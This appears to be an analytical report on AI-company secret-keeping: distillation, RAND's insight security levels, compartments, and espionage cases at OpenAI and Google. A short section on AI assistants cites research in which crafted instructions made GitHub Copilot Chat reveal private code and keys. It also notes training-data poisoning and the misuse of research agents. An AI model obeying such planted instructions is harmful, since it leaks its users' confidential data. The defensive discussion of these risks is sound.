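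DeepSeek had already answered the earlier accusation about R1 in material published with the R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. It said that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI, though the web pages used for pretraining may have contained text written by OpenAI's models. Distillation probably explains only part of the progress of Chinese models. Brundage observed in 2025 that R1 still trailed OpenAI's best models on various tests even if it had learned from them, and Chinese companies have published many methods of their own.

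American developers can make distillation harder but probably cannot stop it while they sell their models to the public. The agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious use, such as new accounts that immediately run at their usage limit, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If a company wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer gets worse answers.

### Which routes an ally would widen

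Admitting an ally to a US-led AGI project would affect these routes very unevenly.

| Route | Would admitting an ally widen it? |
|---|---|
| Job moves | Yes, if the ally's researchers learn the training methods |
| Talks and conversations | Yes, roughly in line with the number of people who know the methods |
| Published papers | Little, if the project approves what its members publish |
| Product behavior | Little, if the model is already on sale |
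| Distillation | Little for a public model, possibly a lot for a secret one |

The risk of leaks through careless conversation or staff moving to competitors depends on how many people learn the methods, whatever their nationality. Fifty more Californians would add about as many opportunities for a careless conversation as fifty Britons. The Californians might be more likely to take what they know to a competitor, because a British employer can make departing staff wait before joining one. Britain also already has many of these insights because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so a project that excluded the British government would not remove them from the country.

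The last row depends on whether the project sells its model. If it does, giving allies access would expose almost nothing new, because Chinese companies can already query the models that American companies offer to the public. If the project kept its best model to itself, officials and companies in allied countries might be the first outsiders able to collect its answers, and a distiller could try to borrow or buy their accounts. Giving allies the weights would reveal more, because anyone holding the weights can read the model's architecture from them.

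Allies could also help prevent distillation. A distiller can spread its requests across many providers and countries so that no single company sees the pattern. The three agencies want allied governments to share what they detect.

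## What it would take to keep an insight secret

The law rarely stops a researcher from carrying an insight to a competitor, so a company that wants to keep one secret has to limit who learns it. In a report that RAND released on July 20, 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISLs) for doing this. Each level is a set of measures that should stop a stronger class of attacker than the level below it. The report leaves companies to decide which insights are worth the cost of protecting.

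### How RAND arrived at its levels

RAND (2024) published a similar framework for model weights, for which it interviewed 32 experts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted it to insights with the help of 20 experts. Ten of them met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately.

The experts answered yes or no to whether each class of attacker could carry out each kind of attack and whether defenses could stop it. The researchers converted the combined answers into scores from 1 to 5 and compared the attackers' scores with the defenses' scores so they could find draft levels that were too weak or stricter than necessary. They also interviewed eight experts at more length.

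The levels rest on expert judgment rather than measured break-ins. Most of the experts worked in security, and only one is listed under AI research, so the panel was better placed to judge how a spy could get in than how much a security rule would slow researchers down. Readers also can't check how closely the experts agreed about a particular attack, because the appendix that should contain the full scores covers another subject.

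The 44 kinds of attack fall into nine categories, which range from stolen passwords to tampering with suppliers. Thirty-eight come from the earlier work on weights. The other six are new, mostly because people can see, hear or remember an insight:

- drawing information out of employees in friendly conversation
- learning it from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
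- looking at a screen over someone's shoulder
- corrupting a model's training data so that the model later gives secrets away

Some of these methods have worked well against other targets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers got sensitive information in 91% of attempts just by looking around, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. A spy could copy a formula from a whiteboard in the same way. In 2004, Australian agents posing as aid workers planted microphones in East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over an oil treaty.

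### Five classes of attacker

The researchers describe each class by the people, time and money it can spend on a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 | One person with some expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies |
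| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The third class also includes insiders, who have much less money but already have access. The most capable states can run more than 100 class 4 operations a year. If Amodei is right that some secrets are worth $100 million, a state could steal one for $10 million and gain far more than it spent. A billion-dollar operation would have to yield many such secrets or a large strategic benefit to be worthwhile. Brundage says that Stuxnet, the computer attack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost about a billion dollars.

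The experts believe someone with $1,000 could also steal a company's secret by exploiting an exposed password, a badly configured system or a former employee.

### What work is like at each level

Each ISL corresponds to the attacker class with the same number and includes all the measures from the levels below it. The company must also protect its weights to a suitable level, because anyone who has the weights can work out part of the method behind them.

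Researchers would hardly notice the security measures at ISL1. Employees sign confidentiality agreements that specifically cover insights. The company runs software to detect intruders on its computers and keeps experimental models off the public internet.

ISL2 introduces need-to-know sharing, which means a team shares sensitive work only with people outside it who have a reason to see it. Managers, rather than software, enforce this rule. The company also encrypts laptops, manages the phones people use for work and collects devices from departing staff. A researcher might have to ask before reading another team's results but could still travel freely.

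ISL3 turns need-to-know sharing into a formal system. The company divides its insights into compartments with code names, lists who may access each one and uses software to enforce the lists. An insider-threat program screens new staff, carries out spot checks and watches for unusual behavior, such as a sudden rise in downloads. Researchers can't use their own laptops or plug in USB drives, and they have to lock away their notes when they leave their desks. Security-conscious defense contractors already work much this way.

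ISL4 also restricts researchers outside the office. They need approval for foreign travel, must report relationships that someone could use to pressure them, and can work remotely only from a few approved locations. The most sensitive systems are not connected to the internet, the buildings have no Wi-Fi, and nobody can open the most valuable files alone. Guards may search bags on the way out. Staff in sensitive jobs must take vacations, so that a colleague who fills in might notice something wrong. The company also puts slightly different false details in copies of a document to help identify whose copy leaked.

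At ISL5, only people with government clearance or equivalent vetting can learn the most sensitive insights. They can discuss these insights only in approved secure areas, can't do any of the work remotely, and may have to live on or next to the site. Nobody belongs to more than one of the top compartments. Even then, the researchers say only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

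Companies can't adopt the upper levels of security quickly, because shielded buildings, clearances and separate suppliers for each compartment can take years to arrange. Some of this would probably need government help.

For ISL5, RAND's benchmark limits access to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign governments or staff. A US-led project that followed it strictly would shut allies out of its most sensitive methods and lose many of the researchers it needs. By one measure, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends clearances or "clearance-like" vetting for AI companies, because ordinary commercial background checks are too weak to catch state-backed infiltrators. Some foreign researchers might qualify if the government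 agreed to vet them under a system looser than RAND's benchmark.

Researchers would also have to accept the restrictions that secrecy requires. At Los Alamos, scientists lived with their families in fenced government housing and could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues. AI researchers have more alternatives. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would go to a startup rather than live in rural North Dakota.

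### Why compartments are the central measure

Compartmentalization means dividing secret work so that each person knows only the part their job requires. This reduces how many people can reveal any one insight and how much a thief can learn from any one person.

Suppose each of a company's 200 researchers has a 1% chance of passing secrets to a rival in a given year, independently of the others. If all of them know everything, the chance that a particular insight leaks that year is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If the company divides them into eight compartments of 25, the chance falls to 22% (1 − 0.99²⁵), and the chance of losing all eight compartments in the same year is less than one in 100,000. Compartments therefore limit how much the company is likely to lose, but the chance that at least one of them leaks is still 87%.

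Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who works on training data at a company called FrontierOrg. Another team has found a training recipe that needs much less compute than competitors' recipes. To help her own team decide which data to prioritize next, Dr. Chen has to combine her results with what the other team knows about how the recipe responds to different data.

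An employee might have a question about another team's recipe. With no compartments or other precautions, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and she saves it to her laptop. At ISL1, she reads it in the company's repository, which every employee can open. At ISL2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary that answers her question without revealing the recipe.

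At ISL3, Dr. Chen's compartment has the code name SUMMIT, and the other team's is ALPINE. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. The transfer system keeps a record and, because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before, alerts security staff. At ISL4, two ALPINE staff must approve the request. Dr. Chen's copy contains a unique marker, and her computer restricts where she can send any file she makes from it.

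At ISL5 she doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content pass on her question. Two ALPINE researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a removable drive.

Dr. Chen could get a correct answer and still make a bad decision if, for example, the recipe works partly because of repeated text that her team plans to delete. Someone who knew both projects might notice, but she doesn't know to ask about repeated text, and the ALPINE researchers don't know about her plan. Eight compartments make 28 pairs of teams (8 × 7 / 2) whose ideas might affect each other this way, and at ISL5 no researcher can read both teams' notes.

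Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that keeping people in a single compartment is particularly hard in AI, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. Brundage points out that compartments leave fewer people looking at each research problem, which could slow progress. The markers and restrictions apply to files, so they can't control what Dr. Chen remembers. If she moved to a competitor, she would still know the summary's main finding, but not the recipe, which she had never seen.

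### Why weights are easier to confine

A company can protect its weights with less disruption because very few people need to read them. RAND describes five security levels for weights, and from the second level up it recommends keeping them only on servers, not laptops. At the third level, staff use the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy, and at the fourth, hardware limits how fast data can leave. Most people at the company can do their jobs under these rules. RAND considered a model's architecture harder to secure, partly because many more people need to know it.

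Confining weights may have become more practical since 2024, when RAND did not think a company could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centers that would run models and protect them from advanced state attackers, partly with devices that let data through in only one direction. RAND says developers could build these data centers today with proven technologies.

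Sella Nevo, who worked on both of RAND's frameworks, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules for weights would affect only small groups, since most work at an AI company doesn't require direct access to the weights. The same isn't true of insights, because people who develop or improve a training method have to know what it is. A company could reasonably choose, for example, the fourth level for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights.

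### Whether the protection is worth the cost

The experts agreed that compartmentalization is essential and that insiders and human spies are among the main dangers. They also largely agreed on what ISL1 and ISL2 should include. But some with backgrounds in traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential against states.

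Security measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration were highly controversial among experts. Those who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would have these drawbacks, and those who stressed the drawbacks generally accepted that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks for a particular organization.

Whether strict security is worthwhile depends partly on how much it would slow research, which the panel did not measure. Suppose a leader's methods are a year ahead of a rival's and both would otherwise improve at the same pace. If security slows the leader's research by a quarter, the leader loses three months of progress each year and its lead is gone in four years. If security halves the pace, the lead lasts two years. The leader might still accept that slowdown if a spy would otherwise steal the entire lead at once.

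Brundage calls a 50% slowdown "simply untenable" for a company with competitors. Its researchers might get annoyed enough to leave for a rival or even another country. He also thinks AI research depends on conversation and access in a way that maintaining a decades-old nuclear weapon may not. He describes the cost of some extreme measures as "potentially infinite", because they could destroy the advantage they are meant to protect.

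Brundage nevertheless argues against people he calls "security doomers", who think that developers can't protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. He would concentrate on protecting the weights of the most capable models, which are large and which few people need to access directly. He points out that governments have generally kept nuclear weapons safe from theft while keeping them ready for use, and that companies protect the secret keys behind secure websites even though billions of people rely on them. He also expects costs to fall if governments and companies work together on better security tools.

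That optimism doesn't extend to most insights. Brundage reasons that a stolen method is useful only on computing hardware, which governments can control relatively well, and that having the best weights matters most in the end. His point about hardware is less reassuring for a rival such as China, which already has enough chips to train models with stolen methods. But he still thinks some algorithmic secrets are probably worth protecting for a time. A company that had already built the facilities could apply ISL4 rules to one team for the few months in which that team's method gives an advantage.

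### AI assistants that know too much

Even careful compartments can fail if employees share an AI assistant. A coding assistant that can search a company's entire codebase may suggest code from a project the user isn't allowed to see. The user then gets around the access list without breaking a rule or even realizing it. An attacker could also deliberately use the assistant to extract secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite researchers who showed in 2025 that specially written instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, reveal source code and access keys from private repositories.

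Intelligence agencies have the same problem. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon's most closely guarded secrets* (German, 2026), former CIA analyst Brian Raymond says that if every analyst's AI assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". An analyst who works on Iraq could ask for the real names of agents in Asia. Raymond now runs a company that sells part of the solution, which is to keep the secrets out of the model's training data. The assistant instead searches a separate library of documents the user is cleared to read and gives the relevant ones to the model. Agencies often set these systems to delete the exchange when the session ends.

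This solution has a drawback for an AI developer. Dr. Chen's assistant would search only SUMMIT's files, so it could not warn her about the repeated text either. A developer might get better research help from an assistant trained on all its code, but the library's access rules would not cover what the model had already learned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that, from ISL2 onward, companies review any use of their most sensitive insights as training data. At ISL4, developers working on sensitive insights could no longer use coding assistants that run on an outside company's servers.

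### If AI systems do the research

AI systems that do research could reduce the number of people who need to know a method. A few supervisors could set goals for many agents that write the code and run the experiments on the company's own servers. Agents don't change employers or talk to other researchers at conferences. An agent with access to both ALPINE and SUMMIT could also tell Dr. Chen to keep the repeated text without explaining why, which would undo some of the harm that compartments do to research. An insight that existed only on those servers would be easier to protect than one that hundreds of people know.

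But anyone who could trick or misuse an agent with access to every compartment might get the secrets in all of them at once. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that companies' internal models can increase the harm a malicious insider does and are also valuable targets for theft.

Suppose the company with 200 researchers replaced 190 of them with AI agents. At the same 1% risk per person, the chance that someone passes on secrets in a given year would fall from 87% to about 10%. But if each of the ten remaining researchers could ask the agents about any project, a spy would need to recruit only one of those researchers to get the secrets in all eight compartments.

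The remaining staff would also have to check the agents' work. When fewer people understand a method, fewer can notice that the agents have made a mistake or done something dangerous. A company could therefore reduce the number of people who know its methods only as far as it had other ways to check the agents' work.

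## How well AI companies guard their insights today

If rivals would get an insight anyway, admitting an ally adds little risk. The argument about allies therefore depends on how well American companies protect their secrets now. Outsiders have limited evidence about this. Two of the best-documented cases are a recording device at OpenAI and the theft of files from Google. People who know the industry have also given warnings, and most descriptions of security measures come from the companies themselves.

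### The recording device at OpenAI

On or about September 30, 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company determined that the recorder had been there since about September 28 and that its contents were encrypted. On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025.

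Alfozan faces one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has convicted him. OpenAI has fired him, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026).

Security cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, though he had no authority to use it. Prosecutors say the cameras also showed him entering to check behind the television after installing the device. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* also reports an allegation that he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build such a recorder. He allegedly asked about voice-activated recording, listening live through a web browser, and encrypting the memory card. OpenAI called the device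 sophisticated and said it had evidence that he planned to place others.

According to the complaint, people often discussed proprietary research and the company's technical progress in the executive conference room. Even if a company divides its researchers into compartments, its executives still need to hear about all of their work, so a hidden microphone in their meeting room could pick up the main findings of several projects in one afternoon.

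### The alleged Saudi connection

Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact on WhatsApp during 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was recruiting him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. "Saudi needs you more then the US!" the royal wrote in May, according to a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). Alfozan allegedly replied "100", meaning that he agreed. Prosecutors say he also told the royal that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. Governments and companies routinely recruit engineers legally, so an attempt to hire him is not in itself evidence that anyone asked him to spy.

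The two sides also disagree about his travel plans. Alfozan and his family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12, and prosecutors say he was "mere days" from fleeing. His lawyers say he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation and planned to spend about two months of paternity leave there. They also say he had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a US citizenship interview scheduled for November. Prosecutors say that after his arrest, a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave sooner.

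Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail on October 19, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Tse was concerned partly because the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered in a letter to cover the entire bail. He asked whether the offer would stand at $10 million and said it looked like a "blank check".

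On November 24 Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. He was to pay half, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He has to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said. "The government doesn't have that." Tse was ruling on bail rather than guilt, but the remark is a reason for caution about how some officials had described the case. When the Justice Department announced the arrest, FBI Director Kash Patel said the recorder was there to capture sensitive communications about OpenAI's "super intelligence technology". The charge does not require prosecutors to prove that Alfozan took any technology or worked for anyone else.

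The defense says prosecutors conceded they had found "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was incomplete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). The day after Tse's ruling, prosecutors asked the court to put Alfozan back in custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that a judge was due to hear that request on December 3.

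It is still unclear whether any of OpenAI's secrets got out. Investigators found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, and prosecutors say that what he meant to do with them "remains under investigation", according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). The number of files is weak evidence of a leak, because a voice-activated recorder could produce hundreds of short files in two days, and most of them might be small talk. OpenAI recovered the device, but a recorder that allows live listening may have transmitted conversations before it was found.

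### The files that Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding's case has gone much further in court. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was recruiting him, he began stealing confidential files, eventually taking more than 2,000 pages. Prosecutors said the files described the hardware and software that let Google's data centers train large AI models, and the files also included some chip designs, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

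According to the 2024 indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. Google didn't notice until December 2023, about 19 months after the theft began, when it detected a later upload. It then checked the records of his network activity and found the earlier ones.

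In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

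Chhabria found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That finding helped Ding on the espionage counts, but it is worrying that a disorganized employee could copy Google's files for a year without anyone stopping him, since the company has some of the most experienced security staff in the industry. A trained spy with the same access might have done better. Google may have improved its monitoring since 2023.

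Ding's case is mainly evidence about the theft of documents. As plain text, 2,000 pages would take up about 6 megabytes, and a limit of one gigabyte a day on outgoing data would let that through in less than nine minutes. A limit that protects model weights would therefore not have stopped him. But nobody could memorize that much text, and reading it aloud would take at least 100 hours, so Ding had to copy files. The copying left records that Google could later search and prosecutors could show to a jury.

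Someone who leaves with a one-page training method memorized creates no such record. If Ding had only explained one of Google's ideas to the Chinese company in conversation, Google would have had no upload to find. Prosecutors would have lacked the evidence that made this case provable and would have had to rely on a witness or an intercepted message.

The case also moved too slowly to protect what Ding took. Almost two years passed between his first uploads and the indictment, and almost two more before the verdict. Prosecution can deter other thieves, but it usually can't protect a secret that loses its value within months.

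### What insiders and analysts have said

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who helped shape the idea of a national AGI project, wrote in June 2024 that the leading AI companies treated security as an afterthought. He said that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and that a spy could learn a great deal by going to San Francisco parties or looking through office windows. Around the same time, the investor Marc Andreessen said he assumed that China had fully penetrated the American companies and was downloading their research and code every night.

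Aschenbrenner had worked at one of these companies, so his account deserves some weight, but he gave few details that outsiders could check. Andreessen presented his claim as an assumption. Both statements are more than two years old, and companies have since hired many security staff. Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. Neither criminal case confirms his prediction. Ding took his files before Aschenbrenner made it, and nobody has shown that Alfozan's recordings reached a rival.

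He did not think the problem was hopeless. He estimated that only dozens of people at any one company needed the details of a given breakthrough, even if many more had to know the general idea. He also pointed to trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an employee could destroy the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor.

In a 2024 paper proposing an allied project, Belfield wrote that no company met the third of RAND's five security levels for weights, though he did not assess the companies individually. By RAND's definition, a company below that level probably can't stop criminal groups or insiders, let alone a capable state. Weights are easier to confine than insights, so a company that could not protect its weights from an insider probably protected its training methods no better.

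In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*. They were criticizing the government, but companies need its help to defend against the most capable spy agencies.

### What the companies do now

Companies have begun to describe some of their defenses. At Meta, the superintelligence group works in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to Financial Times reporting summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also separates private meeting rooms from those open to visitors and sets different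 access rules for each. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has been its head of corporate security since August 2025.

Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets its staff strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risks. It has recruited people from US intelligence agencies to watch for threats among its employees. In a filing before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic said people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that states or competitors could pressure employees after they join.

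Several of these measures resemble those in ISL3, the middle level of RAND's scale for insights, which calls for an insider-threat program and software-enforced access lists. The companies' disclosures do not show whether any of them meets all of that level's requirements. "Access controls" could mean that 20 people can read a new training recipe or that 500 can. OpenAI also had rules about who could use its executive conference room, but they did not keep the recorder out. OpenAI may have adopted some of the measures in the November article in response to the recorder's discovery.

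Hiring figures are easier to compare. Revelio Labs, which tracks workforce data, counted the people AI companies hired for counterintelligence (detecting and stopping spies). The numbers below come from *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) and cover 2026 only to mid-November.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
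| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. Even at the top of that range, Anthropic's 56 hires over the three years would cost $28 million a year, about a quarter of the value Amodei put on a single secret of a few lines of code. Anthropic could justify the expense if these people prevented one such theft every three or four years. The hiring figures are a poor measure of security, because they count people hired rather than people employed, and because a company might hire more after becoming more careful or after finding more spies. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a risk management firm, said demand for experienced people exceeds supply.

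### More approaches, and a strike force disbanded

A New York Times investigation published in December 2026 found that foreign spies were targeting AI companies more often and more aggressively, according to IANS. The threat came from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China. The investigation drew on court records and more than 20 interviews, including some with company employees, security experts and people who used to work in law enforcement.

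One engineer in Google's AI division described meeting a woman at a New York gym. She said she came from a small place in California near his hometown, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her to Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account. A member of the security team estimated that suspected "honey traps", in which a spy uses romance or sex to gain someone's trust, had nearly doubled in a year. This is one person's estimate at one company, and some of the increase may be due to employees learning to report such encounters.

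Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave their staff advice on espionage this year. The advice ranged across the companies from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. Some companies discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. These precautions guard against spies who approach staff in person, which no computer system can prevent, but they also make it harder for researchers to meet colleagues elsewhere.

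Senior executives are targets too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia admitted in November to an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. US officials reportedly believe that China's Ministry of State Security recruited her. China denies this, and Jensen Huang has told House committee leaders that he does not believe she was a spy. Nvidia's board does not think that company secrets were compromised, according to Ma, but even a thorough investigation would struggle to establish what two people said in private.

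The Trump administration has disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, one of the federal offices that pursued technology theft, according to six people the Times cited. The Biden administration created the strike force in early 2023, and the Justice and Commerce Departments ran it jointly. It had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. A White House official said the Trump administration had taken a series of enforcement and counterintelligence actions to protect American technology.

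In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the president told agencies to work with willing AI companies on protecting their technology, including by helping them vet staff. On November 5 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to guard against misuse of advanced AI by foreign states and criminals. It is too early to tell whether the task force will replace the investigators who worked on the strike force. If it doesn't, the public may hear of fewer thefts even if spies are stealing more, because much of what outsiders know comes from prosecutions.

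### Why known cases do not give a leak rate

Two prominent cases in about three years might suggest that leaks are rare. But that count includes only incidents that someone detected and then made public. If a company detects a fraction d of its leaks, independently of one another, the chance that it notices none of k leaks is:

(1 − d)ᵏ

| Leaks in a year | Chance of noticing none if it detects half | If it detects 10% | If it detects 1% |
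|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 3% | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | less than 0.1% | 12% | 82% |

If a company detects one leak in ten and loses five insights in a year, it has a better than even chance of detecting none of the losses. The real detection rate is unknown and must vary with the kind of leak. Ding's uploads and the OpenAI recorder both left physical or digital traces. A conversation at a party usually leaves none, so the publicly known cases probably overrepresent thefts of large amounts of material and provide little evidence about leaks of memorized ideas.

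Statistics on spying outside AI companies have the same weakness. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at American defense contractors, identified about 2,900 attempts by foreign entities to get sensitive information or technology in fiscal 2025, up from about 2,700 in its previous report. Over the same period, reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to 22,000. The threat could therefore appear to have grown or shrunk, depending on which measure a reader uses. The drop may only mean that the agency received fewer reports of harmless contacts.

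Companies also have reasons to keep leaks quiet. Admitting that a rival has its best methods could worry a company's investors and customers, and a lawsuit might force it to describe the secret in more detail than it would like. Google learned of Ding's uploads in late 2023, but the public heard about them only when prosecutors charged him in March 2024. A company may never disclose a leak that is too vague to prosecute.

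In other situations a company gains by stressing the danger. When Amodei warned about stolen secrets, he also asked for government help. A company about to sell shares has a legal incentive to list every plausible threat, so that investors can't later complain that it hid one. Accusing a competitor of theft can also make the competitor's progress look less impressive, as xAI's failed suit against OpenAI might have done. Officials who want larger budgets and firms that sell security services have similar incentives. The warnings may still be true, but the number of warnings, like the number of prosecutions, is a poor measure of leaks.

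### What baseline the evidence supports

Andreessen's assumption that China gets everything is hard to reconcile with how Chinese companies have behaved. If Chinese developers had received OpenAI's method for training reasoning models as soon as it existed, they might have released a comparable model at about the same time as OpenAI, but DeepSeek released one four months later. US agencies also say Chinese companies put great effort into distilling American models, which would be less necessary if they already had the training recipes.

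This evidence is suggestive at best. Distillation is so cheap that a company might use it even if it had the recipe, and a shortage of chips could explain a delay. An intelligence service may also not share what it steals with companies, to protect its source, or may fail to use it. Moscow at first made no use of the British report on the atomic bomb that it obtained in 1941.

There is even less support for the claim that companies keep nearly all their insights from a determined state. An employee whom the judge considered disorganized took thousands of pages from Google. If the allegations against Alfozan are true, a single engineer bugged a room where OpenAI's leaders met. Under RAND's framework, even a company that fully met ISL3 would not be expected to stop a leading state-sponsored group, and no public evidence shows that any company goes beyond that level to protect its insights.

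A reasonable baseline therefore lies between those extremes and depends on how long the insight has to stay secret. If p is the chance that an insight leaks within a year and the risk is constant, the chance that it leaks within t years is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. The annual figures in this table are assumptions, because nobody has measured them.

| Chance of a leak within a year | Within six months | Within three months |
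|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 11% | 5% |
| 60% | 37% | 20% |
| 90% | 68% | 44% |

Even a company with a 90% annual risk of losing a secret would have a better than even chance of keeping it for three months. A company with weak security can therefore still get a useful lead from an insight whose value fades quickly. An insight that stays valuable for years is much harder to keep secret for that long, unless very few people know it.

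The baseline should also differ from one insight to another. A state that has to choose its targets would concentrate on methods it has heard are important, and it could more easily get an idea that hundreds of employees discuss than one known only to a team of ten. Only the companies know how many people can describe each of their best methods, so a government deciding whether to admit allies would need to ask them.

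## How much risk each additional ally adds

The risk an additional ally adds depends on how well it keeps secrets and on how much would leak without it. If an insight would have leaked from an American company anyway, a member of an allied delegation who passes it on may speed up the leak but does not add one. Two people who trust Britain equally can therefore disagree about admitting it if they differ on how much would leak anyway.

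### The case for keeping allies out

A person who knows an algorithmic insight can often explain it in a few minutes, and once a rival learns it, the leak can't be undone. Each ally that joins a project brings people whom American officials did not choose. The officials might have to rely on the ally's background checks, and if someone talked after returning home, the officials would need the ally's help to investigate.

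An ally might also have less reason to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness, his 2024 essay series on the path to AGI, that American companies face a tragedy of the commons. A security measure that slows research by 10% may hurt a company that adopts it alone, even if the country would be better off if every company adopted it. He applies the argument only to companies, but a small ally would have a similar incentive. It would bear the burden of its own precautions, while much of the damage from a leak would fall on the United States.

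That damage could exceed what the ally contributes. An ally that paid for a quarter of a project's chips would give the project a third more compute than it could afford alone. A leaked insight that doubled a rival's efficiency would more than cancel that gain. Aschenbrenner thinks American algorithmic secrets together could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute, if companies can keep them.

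Belfield calls such security concerns legitimate and serious but thinks strict security could reduce the risk. RAND's single-country benchmark for its highest security level comes closer to ruling out allies.

### The case that allies add little

If Marc Andreessen is right that China downloads the American companies' research every night, excluding Britain would protect nothing. Excluding it would also protect little if a great many people already know the secrets, and Aschenbrenner estimated that thousands had access to the most important ones. If 2,000 people at American companies know a method, 20 British researchers would increase that number by 1%. Turning them away would also deprive the United States of their work and Britain's money.

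Some of the secrets are already in allied countries. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that, unless companies changed course, China's leading AGI laboratories would be in "San Francisco and London", because China could take whatever the companies there discovered.

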